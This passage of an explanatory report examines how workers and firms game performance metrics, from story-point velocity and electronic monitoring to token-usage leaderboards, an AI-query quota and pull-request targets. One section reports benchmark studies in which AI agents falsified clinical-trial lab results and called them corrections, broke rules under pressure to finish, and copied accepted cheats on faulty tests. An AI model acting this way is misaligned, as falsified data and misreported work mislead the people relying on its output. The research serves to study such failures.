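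Velocity can also fail to show a single team's gains in skill. As Xebia's *Size Does Matter* points out, better tools and more automation reduce the effort a story needs, so the team gives it fewer points. A team that used to finish ten 3-point stories might learn to finish fifteen similar stories, now rated 2 points each, and get 50 per cent more done at an unchanged velocity of 30. A manager with a velocity target would see no progress, and the team would have a good reason to keep rating the stories as 3s.

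Teams also differ in sprint length, members, scale and product, all of which affect velocity, according to InfoQ's *Comparing Velocity Across Teams* (2010). *On the Current Measurement Practices in Agile Software Development* (Javdani et al., 2013) adds that any change in a team's membership makes its old velocity invalid, and that even adding highly skilled people may lower it. AI tools widen the differences between teams. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, gives the example of a story that takes 2 hours with AI or 16 without, not counting the time to check the result.

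*Efficient Story Point Estimation With Comparative Learning* (2025) reports that machine-learning models trained on one project's story points predict another project's points poorly, which also shows how local the unit is. To make planning easier, some agile approaches recommend that a company require all its teams to use the same scale. Jeffries considers this a trap, because once the numbers look comparable, managers find it very hard not to compare them.

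### Evidence on velocity and quality

The case against velocity targets rests mostly on reasoning and practitioners' experience, and the few studies are small. In *Beneficial and Harmful Agile Practices for Product Quality*, Theobald and Diebold (2017) had participants at conferences and company events stick coloured dots on posters to score each practice's effect on a goal as +2, +1, −1 or −2. Velocity averaged −1.57 for its effect on product quality, while test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code, averaged +1.93.

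Only seven people rated velocity's effect on quality. Three gave it −1 and four gave it −2, and all four −2 ratings came from one conference. The scale had no zero, participants chose which effects to rate, and they could see earlier ratings when adding their own. Theobald and Diebold advise readers to look only at whether a rating is positive or negative. They suggest, as one participant told them, that quality suffers when managers use velocity to track teams' efficiency or decide on incentives. These seven ratings are a reason to investigate, but they can't show how often velocity does harm.

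Pham and Neumann (2024), in *How to Measure Performance in Agile Software Development?*, reviewed five papers and held two group interviews, with six developers and two product owners, at a German company that makes software for insurers. They warn that teams might manipulate velocity to look more or less productive, but they could not have observed this at the company, which didn't use velocity. Some of the developers thought story points seemed of little use to them partly because they had no velocity figure. The study is stronger evidence that teams want velocity for planning than that they manipulate it.

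Wolpers's exercise shows that people can quickly think of ways to raise velocity, but not how many teams use them. He says managers think of them too. Norton's cases come from real teams. In the NDC Oslo talk, he showed one team whose velocity kept rising while its code quality fell, until velocity fell sharply too. Velocity levelled off after the team began to repair the code. This is the pattern Jeffries describes, but the team had also been working long hours, so exhaustion may have contributed. Norton also didn't say whether the team had a velocity target.

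Two of Norton's other cases raise doubts about velocity even when nobody inflates it. One product owner had estimated how much money each feature would earn, and the team's velocity showed no relationship to the value it delivered, partly because the team wasn't doing the most valuable work first. At another organisation, managers were pressing developers to go faster. A feature took 40 days on average to get from idea to release, but only four of those were development, so cutting development to three days would still have left users waiting 39 days.

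### Has anyone measured point inflation?

Controlled measurements of point inflation are scarce. A convincing study would give some teams a velocity target, leave similar teams without one, and check whether the teams with targets began to assign more points to the same work. No published study appears to have done this.

Vetrò and colleagues tracked how many hours each point took over four projects. If points inflate and nothing else changes, the hours per point should fall. They stayed constant in one project, rose slightly in two and fell slightly in the fourth. Only the fall was statistically significant, with a weak correlation of −0.165 between hours per point and sprint number. That team was also learning a new technology, so it could have become faster as it learned. The researchers didn't study the effect of a target, but their results suggest that points do not inevitably inflate.

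A rising estimate doesn't prove gaming, because the work itself may have changed. Pasuksmit, Thongtanunam and Karunasekera (2022), in *Story points changes in agile iterative development*, examined 19,349 work items from seven open-source projects. On average, teams changed the points on 10 per cent of items after assigning them to a sprint. More than half of these changes were increases, typically of 58 to 100 per cent, comparable to a jump from 3 to 5 points. Teams had edited the written details of 33 to 60 per cent of the items they rescored, compared with 9 to 17 per cent of the others, and the edits to rescored items often altered the scope of the work.

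A firm could check for inflation by slipping some finished stories from a year ago, without their old scores, into the team's estimation meetings. If stories that once averaged 3 points now average 5, scores have probably inflated by about two-thirds. The team might recognise some of the stories, and any improvement in tools since then would lower the new scores and hide part of the inflation. The check would also fail if developers feared the result, because they could give the old stories low scores.

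## What changes when software does the tracking

Developers have to stop work to estimate story points, but a firm can now count many other things automatically because work tools log calls, messages, edits and keystrokes. Software can also use these logs to rank workers, set next week's targets, or suspend a worker whose figure drops too low. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which means using software to do all or part of a manager's job of instructing, monitoring and evaluating staff.

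*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of algorithmic management tool. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firm had at least one, and more than three-quarters said it had ten or more. The share with at least one averaged 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40 per cent in Japan. Tools that set targets, reward or penalise performance, or keep a leaderboard were much less common outside the United States, at 35 per cent in the European countries and 11 per cent in Japan.

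These figures overstate how far software has replaced managers, because the OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data about workers. A study for the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most current tools assist managers and leave decisions to them, though the tools often make the work more intense.

### How automation changes the reasons to game

Counting used to cost money, so firms had to decide which figures were worth collecting. Software has made counting almost free, and the easiest course now is to measure whatever the software already records. A support centre's phone system logs how long each call lasts but not whether the advice was right, so a reward for short calls gives staff a reason to hang up before they have solved the problem. Software tracking could reduce gaming if it covered work that nobody used to measure, for instance by showing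 whether the same customer rings again within a week. But the European firms in the OECD survey were more likely to track working time, speed and completed tasks than what people said in calls and emails, and tracking of that kind should make gaming worse.

Continuous feedback helps people learn faster, whether they are learning to do the job or to game the metric. Someone who gets a score once a year can hardly tell which of their habits raised it. With a dashboard that updates every minute, a support agent who passes a difficult caller to another department can watch the average call time fall. But continuous tracking makes deadlines harder to game. If a firm totals its orders each day over the last 365 days, instead of by calendar year, an order counts for 365 days whether it is dated 31 December or 2 January.

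Software can also rank everyone at no extra cost, and some companies now rank staff by their use of AI tools. A ranking puts pressure on people who would otherwise not game the metric. Suppose ten support agents each handle 50 calls a day, and the firm warns the two with the lowest counts, choosing by lot when scores are tied. If three agents start cutting callers off and reach 60 calls, the other seven each face a 29 per cent risk of a warning, up from 20, although their work hasn't changed. Once eight agents are cutting callers off, the last two are certain to get a warning. A fixed standard of 50 calls would not put this pressure on them.

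Automatic penalties have mixed effects. Software has no quota to meet, so it lacks the motive that led the sales managers Benson studied to keep weak sellers and lower quotas when their own results were at stake. But workers who can lose their income before they can explain a bad figure have more reason to protect that figure. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by the campaign group Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries. Drivers for ride-hailing apps said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

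In the group's survey of app workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

Logs also leave out the circumstances. In Italy, the delivery company Deliveroo used a system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A dispatcher who knew the riders could have told which ones were ill and which were unreliable. A court in Bologna ruled the practice unlawful in 2020.

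Gaming is also safer when the people who read the figures can't see the work. University of Kansas' *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (2017) describes a study in which a researcher spent more than a year with the desk sales unit of a large telecommunications company. Upper managers saw the reported numbers but did not check whether staff had done the work behind them. According to Niki den Nieuwenboer, who co-wrote the study, this left room to produce the numbers unethically.

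### Logs that expose gaming

A detailed log can also reveal gaming. Jacob and Levitt could detect cheating teachers only because they had every pupil's answer to every question, and the spike in ambulance times was visible only because services recorded the minute crews arrived. A support centre can check whether the agents with the shortest calls have the most customers who ring back the next day. Agents can't easily fake the record of those later calls, because customers make them.

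Records of activity alone are less useful. In 2024, Bloomberg News reported that Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. A system that only counts key presses won't detect a gadget that presses a key, because the count is accurate. A fuller log might show the same key pressed every 30 seconds for three hours while no document changed.

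Even if the firm caught the gadget, it still wouldn't know who was doing good work. An analyst who spends an hour thinking about a client's pension leaves the same gap in the log as one who has gone shopping. If the firm treats every gap as idleness, the conscientious analyst has a reason to buy a gadget too.

Automatic detection also makes mistakes, and these matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of a firm's 1,000 staff fake their activity, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 18 fakers and about 20 innocent people. If the firm dismissed everyone on the list, it would be wrong more than half the time. A manager who instead used the list to decide whom to talk to would have about 38 conversations rather than 1,000.

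### What studies of monitored workers have found

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined the results of 70 independent samples. The table converts their correlations into the gap between monitored and unmonitored staff, assuming that half the people in a study are monitored:

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Gap for monitored staff, in standard deviations |
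|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 0.20 lower |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.22 higher |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.02 lower |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.18 higher |

All of these gaps are small, and the one for performance is practically zero. Siegel and colleagues had registered a prediction that monitored staff would perform better, as an earlier meta-analysis had found. The result went against that prediction and weakens one of the main reasons employers give for monitoring. Performance targets and feedback appeared to make the effects on satisfaction and stress worse.

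Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately breaking an organisation's norms, for example by working slowly, wasting materials or humiliating a colleague. This is much broader than gaming, so the 0.09 correlation is only indirect evidence that monitored staff game their figures more. It also doesn't show whether the monitoring came first, since a firm may install it because staff already break the rules.

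An experiment by the management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues avothe problem of not knowing whether monitoring or misconduct came first. They gave 200 US employees a series of tasks and told some that they would be monitored electronically. Those who expected monitoring were more likely to cheat (Fortune, 2022). Thiel and colleagues concluded that monitored workers shift responsibility for their actions onto whoever is watching, so their own moral standards restrain them less. The finding is surprising enough that it should be tested in real jobs, because experimental tasks can't show whether the effect would last for months or persist under a serious threat of dismissal.

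Monitoring may also affect people in opposite ways. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports on work by the economists James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and their co-authors. The standard theory treats employees as "rational cheaters" who take advantage when they are unlikely to get caught, so closer monitoring restrains them. But the economists argue that other employees refrain from cheating out of goodwill towards their employer, and strict monitoring can erode that goodwill. If monitoring made half a firm's staff 5 per cent more productive and the other half 5 per cent less, the average effect would be zero even though everyone's productivity had changed.

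The effects also depend on how the employer monitors. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found no performance gain from monitoring without an explicit purpose. Workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

Some monitoring is associated with better work. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that call-centre staff scored higher on call quality when they were assessed more often. Part of that gain could come from staff learning what the assessors look for, but an assessment of call quality is much closer to the outcome than a count of keystrokes. Siegel and colleagues also cite a study in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a specific limit. The airline wants to save fuel, and a captain can't easily fake how much an aircraft burns.

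### Legal limits on automated decisions

In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers who used these tools thought their own decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about the effect on workers. The most common concern, at 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic, which would make it hard to correct a score that lacked context.

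European Union law already restricts decisions that software makes alone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 825 million euros under the EU's general privacy law, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers for low customer ratings or suspected fraud, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority found that drivers had received no warning and that people had not adequately reviewed the decisions. Uber said it would appeal.

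The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further for the roughly 43 million people there who work through apps. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers gain the right to contest automated decisions that affect their working conditions.

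Most of these workers did not yet have the new rights in early December 2026. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing protections.

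Human review will restore lost context only if the reviewer has time to look for it. A reviewer with 200 suspensions to check in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and will probably approve most of them. A platform could then report that a person had reviewed every case, and the number of reviews would become another proxy.

Telling workers how the software scores them also has a drawback. A driver who knows that five refusals in a week trigger a suspension can refuse four rides for no good reason. But secrecy distorted behavior too. Drivers who weren't sure what would hurt their ratings accepted rides they thought were unsafe, which they could have refused if they had known the rule.

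### When the worker is an AI agent

Firms also set targets for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated jobs in which a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model falsified the laboratory results of the 25 who did not and described the changes as corrections.

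Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 0.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 per cent for most models. Newer models were not reliably better than the ones they replaced. The rate fell in five of nine model families, but rose from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. Language models scored the runs without human checks, and Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test, so these rates do not predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

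Pressure to finish a task can have a similar effect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Pressing the models to keep going until they had finished raised violations from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 per cent when the user stated it in the instructions.

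Agents can also copy cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent broke it after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

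Like the agents, people respond to pressure and example. Chicago teachers cheated more when low scores carried penalties, and suspected cheating clustered within schools. Vaid compares the agents' behaviour to research showing that people follow a rule less when they see others break it with approval. But approval can't fully explain the agents' cheating, because 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. The record also contained working code they could imitate.

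The comparison between agents and workers fails on motives. An agent earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so it doesn't fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker weighs pay against the burden of effort. Its behaviour depends on its training and instructions, and a firm can change the instructions in minutes. Under pressure to finish, the agents tested by Lee and colleagues broke a rule about a fifth as often when it was in the user's instructions as when it was in a document. Moving a rule from the staff handbook to an email would rarely affect a sales team as much.

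A firm can also replace an agent that has picked up a bad habit. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the 32 per cent among agents whose first problem came with an empty record. However, a firm that runs 500 copies of one model may get the same shortcut from nearly all of them, whereas among 500 salespeople some would probably refuse to cheat and a few might report the others.

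## What happened when companies set targets for AI use and AI-assisted output

Companies also track how much their employees use AI. Some have an AI-use mandate, which requires employees to use AI tools, often with a minimum count. Others track token spend, the number of tokens an employee's AI tools process. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. AI providers bill by the token, so a company already has a usage figure for each employee. By the spring of 2026, staff at some technology companies were deliberately running up their counts, a habit known as tokenmaxxing.

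### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

An employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dashboard came down after press coverage, and that Meta later told engineers it would not judge their impact by token counts. The dashboard was unofficial, but staff had reason to think a high count would impress their superiors. Executives at Nvidia and Meta suggested that a good engineer's token bill should be a substantial fraction of their pay. Salesforce set a minimum monthly spend on tokens.

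Amazon employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). In May, an analyst quoted in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) warned that this might turn AI use into a game. Amazon removed the leaderboard the same month, after the practice raised concerns about computing costs.

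Running an agent on a pointless task is gaming rather than falsification, because the agent does process the tokens. Unlike inflating story points, it also adds directly to the company's costs, which gives managers a reason to notice. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between token spend and finished features "is not there yet".

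In October 2026, Amazon sent its software engineers new guidance, which Terkowitz (2026) made public in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Terkowitz, a vice-president at the company, called token counts and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. Under the guidance, discovering that AI doesn't help with a piece of work is "a finding, not a failing", so the engineer should document why and tell their manager.

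Amazon kept counting AI use, though. Terkowitz also wrote that usage correlates well with the results Amazon cares about. Osmonbekov reports that the guidance encourages managers to find out why the lightest users on their teams use AI so little, and whether the heaviest users' output is rising to match their use. This is close to what Austin called informational measurement. But the guidance also says it is appropriate for engineers to consider these figures when thinking about their careers, so a cautious engineer would probably still keep their count up.

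### A lawsuit over usage data in Meta's layoffs

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in federal court in Oakland, California, on 13 July 2026. They were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta had decided to lay off. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, they allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly using token-usage dashboards, records of keystrokes and activity, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. All 26 had taken legally protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. They argue that employees cannot build up many of these scores while on leave, and that Meta made no allowance for this.

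*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports Meta's reply that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. The plaintiffs had received notice but were still employed when they sued. Their account is an allegation, and Meta's reply leaves open whether those people saw usage figures when they made the decisions.

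Suppose two engineers each use 10 million tokens per working week, but one spends 13 of the last 26 weeks on parental leave. Their totals are 260 million and 130 million. A manager who ranks staff by the six-month total will put the second engineer far below the first, although they work in the same way and neither has gamed the metric. Dividing by weeks worked would correct this, but it wouldn't correct for a disability that reduces someone's output while they are at work.

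### A quota of 200 queries a month

Press reports show that some people inflate their AI use, but not how many. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, could measure this because they had the text and time of every query that staff sent to one company's AI assistant. In March 2025 the company, an unnamed medical device maker in China, opened the assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, including salespeople, engineers and administrators. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare a pitch for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. Even so, only 14.8 per cent of eligible employees tried it in the first month.

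On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered them all to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and anyone who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

The share of staff who had ever used the assistant then rose to 46 per cent by the end of April and 59.1 per cent by the end of June. The order applied to every branch at once, so Gong and colleagues had no comparison group and could not tell how many people would have tried it anyway. But the share tripled in the first month of the mandate, so the mandate very likely had some effect. After three months, about two-fifths of the staff had still not sent a query, despite the threat of a fine.

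Those who did use the assistant aimed for the target. Among employees who sent any queries in a month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Use also rose late in the month, from about 3 per cent of the month's queries on each working day in the first half to 7 to 8 per cent on each of the last few days. For someone who sends 200 a month, that is an increase from 6 queries a day to about 15.

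Employees who found the assistant useful might also stop at 200 queries or catch up at the end of the month, so the content of the queries is better evidence of gaming. Thirty-one per cent of the queries either had nothing to do with work or repeated word for word a query that the same employee had sent earlier that month. A language model classified the queries as work-related or not, and its classifications agreed well with those of three people who checked a sample of 1,000.

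The 31 per cent is only a rough measure of gaming. It includes some innocent use, because some people repeat a question hoping for a better answer, and some would ask an office chatbot about their holidays even without a quota. The researchers' method also misses some gaming, because an employee who rewords an old question, or asks a sensible one and ignores the answer, looks like a genuine user.

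### What disappeared when the company halved the quota

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at the queries. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as binding, while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

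This confusion let Gong and colleagues compare, in any month, branches that had switched with branches that had not. The design is called staggered because the branches switched at different times. Suppose the average employee goes from 100 queries a month to 60 in a branch that has just switched, and from 100 to 90 in a branch that still has the old target. Something that affected the whole firm, such as a public holiday, could explain a drop of 10 in both branches. The researchers would attribute the remaining drop of 30 in the first branch to the lower target.

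They estimated that the lower target cut the average by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30 per cent. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of these, or about 90 per cent. The average fell by much less than 100 partly because it includes everyone who sent no queries.

The pattern of use also changed:

| Behaviour | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who sent exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
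| Active users who beat the target by more than 10 per cent | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Employees still aimed for the target after it was lowered, but those who wanted to use the assistant for its own sake had more freedom to do so. Employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate also sent fewer repeated and off-task queries once the target fell, so reluctant users were not the only ones who had been padding their numbers.

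Work-related queries fell by only 2.7 per employee a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. The company may still have lost some useful work, since the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 12 queries to a gain of 6. When the researchers allowed each branch to follow its own trend, the loss was larger and marginally significant, though repeated and off-task queries still made up most of the total drop. The number of queries with the highest score for relevance to work rose by 11.5 per employee.

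Sales also rose after the target fell. Gong and colleagues had individual sales figures for just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the increase was 7 per cent. Eight branches are few for an estimate like this, and the plausible range is about 1 to 14 per cent. The result held when the researchers left out any one branch, and sales had not already been rising in the branches that switched.

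The time saved seems too small to explain the gain by itself. An employee who stopped sending 60 useless queries a month, at a minute each, would save one hour. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have started using the assistant for better purposes, or that the end-of-month rush had been interfering with sales work. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A branch that passed on the memo promptly might also have made some other change at the same time, although branches that switched early looked much like those that did not.

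The study gives unusually direct evidence that the higher target was mostly producing padding by the time the company lowered it. It doesn't show that the company should have had no target, because few people used the assistant before the mandate and no branch tried dropping the mandate. The results resemble the example of the programmer's bonus, in which a modest rate improved the product and a higher one undid the gain.

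### Token spend at a company with no target

There is reason to doubt a usage count even when nobody is gaming it. Agarwal and colleagues studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. JetBrains had set no target for token spend, so its engineers had little reason to inflate theirs. For five weeks in the summer of 2026, the researchers used company records to compare the tokens each engineer's coding agents used each week with the engineer's commits, which are saved changes to the code.

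In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10 per cent more commits, with a plausible range of 2 to 25 per cent. If tokens measured output, they should have produced about twice as much. In weeks when they made twice their usual number of commits, they used only about 20 per cent more tokens. Differences in skill or role between engineers don't explain the weak link, because these figures compare different weeks for the same engineer.

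The researchers also ranked the weeks by number of commits and divided them into five groups. Within each group, they compared a week of heavy spending (the 90th percentile) with a week of light spending (the 10th). The heavy week used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens, depending on the group, for a similar number of commits.

Commits are a crude measure of work, and crude measures make relationships look weaker than they are. The researchers tried to correct for this by using lines changed as a second measure. With that correction, twice as many commits went with roughly 40 per cent more tokens, a stronger link but still far from double. They also checked whether the commits came later than the token use. The link was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days, so delay explains little of the gap.

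Much of the token use depended on how engineers used the agents. A coding agent sends the earlier conversation and files back to the model at each step, so long sessions use many tokens without producing more code. The typical call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Engineers also used about 45 per cent more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used a new model that became available during the study. An engineer could reach a token target by leaving one long session open or choosing the newest model, without inventing pointless tasks.

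JetBrains did not necessarily waste the tokens. In 89 per cent of the answers about coding agents in a company survey, technical staff said they had used the agent that week for something besides coding, such as research, data analysis or planning. A prototype that persuades a team to abandon a bad idea may be worth more than 20 commits, but the tokens spent on it would look unproductive if measured by commits. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most about two-fifths of the spending did not vary with the week's commits. Some of that spending may have paid for valuable work, but some of it certainly did not. When employees were asked what had made them lose time, about half of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or poor output from the agent.

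Most of the technical staff said agents saved them time, typically 10 hours a week. Such estimates are unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which developers took 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been faster.

Terkowitz says token use tracks output well at Amazon, but the JetBrains results are hard to reconcile with that as a general claim. A team's spending was no more closely related to its commits than an individual's was. Amazon may be looking at different results, though, or at differences between teams that aren't due only to AI. A well-run team might adopt new tools early and also deliver more, so token use would correlate with delivery even if the tokens added nothing.

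The 10 per cent figure also can't be used to predict what a target would do, because these engineers chose how much to spend. A target might achieve more than that among people who have never tried the tools, as the quota at the medical-device company probably did at first. It might achieve less among people who already use them, because padding the count is easier than finding another good use for an agent. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, so some of its engineers' spending may have been on testing the company's own products.

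### A goal of doubling merged pull requests

A company can instead set a target for what people produce with AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to that code. The number is easy to game because a developer can split one change into five pull requests.

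*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the email. The company's own measure, which counted merged pull requests and included engineers who had produced none that month, rose slightly more, by a factor of 2.3.

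He and colleagues checked for gaming in four ways. They began with timing, because pressure from a target should affect everyone soon after the announcement. Output barely changed when the email went out. It rose by about 12 per cent when developers began using AI, whenever that was, and kept growing as they used it more. Developers who had not adopted AI served as a comparison group because they faced the same target.

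They found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and that the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Pull requests would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work.

Developers might also pad their output with trivial changes, such as routine updates. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by type, using clues such as their titles, and found that new features and bug fixes had grown faster than the total. At the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer's pull requests had risen 2.1-fold for new features and 2.6-fold for bug fixes, compared with 1.8-fold overall.

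Finally, developers might have met the target by working longer. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1 and did a little more work in the evenings and at weekends. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that developers met the target mainly by splitting up their work or working longer hours. They are weaker evidence against padding in general. AI tools make it far easier to inflate figures, so padding would produce extra pull requests when developers adopted the tools, just as a real gain would. AI tools can also write long code for small purposes, which would make pull requests larger but no more useful. Some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired faults that AI introduced, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

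### What happened to code review

The target did not count code review. Before a pull request is merged, a colleague normally reads it to look for mistakes, which also spreads knowledge of the code across the team.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

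Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| Type of human review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, so they were not neglecting review to write code. But most of the extra code was merged after being approved without comment or with no human review. The number of changes that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold.

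The company set a crude target that was easy to game, but its developers seem to have met it largely by writing more software rather than by inflating the number while doing the same work. The harm appeared in a part of the job that the target left out, as we would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it didn't show up in the number of merged pull requests.

The study didn't test how well the automated reviewers worked, so it is unclear whether the loss of human review did any harm. If the automated reviewers caught as many mistakes as people had, the company saved a great deal of skilled time. The available evidence is mildly reassuring. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not receive an unusual number of quick fixes. But these measures would miss faults that nobody has found yet, and changes that nobody examined closely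 may contain some.

He and colleagues had no data on defects that reached customers, service failures, how hard the new code will be to maintain, or what it accomplished. A company could double its number of features without adding any that customers want. So the study shows that output rose, but not that productivity doubled in the sense the chief technology officer presumably intended.

It is also unclear how much difference the target made. The email reached everyone at once, so He and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of other changes across the company. They regard it as a catalyst, since many developers started using AI soon afterwards. But better models and an unlimited budget for AI tools might have led the same developers to start without a target. The size of the effect of adopting AI is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start, and one of the stricter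 methods of estimating it gave a result that was not statistically significant.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the company's main coding agent rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A company that set its target in tokens would have recorded a 20-fold improvement. The spending could still easily pay for itself if the extra software is worth having, because $856 a month is far less than a developer's salary.

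## Which ways of measuring resist gaming

An employer that suspects a number is misleading can change the measure, change what depends on it, or check it against something else. Each remedy blocks some kinds of gaming but not others. Most of the evidence comes from single cases, because researchers have seldom compared the remedies.

### Smaller rewards and figures that carry none

Weaker rewards reduce the motive to game a metric, because padding a number takes time and carries some risk. The closest field evidence is from the medical-device company that halved its AI-query quota, after which the queries that disappeared were mostly useless. This was not a direct test of weaker rewards, since the company lowered the target but kept the penalty.

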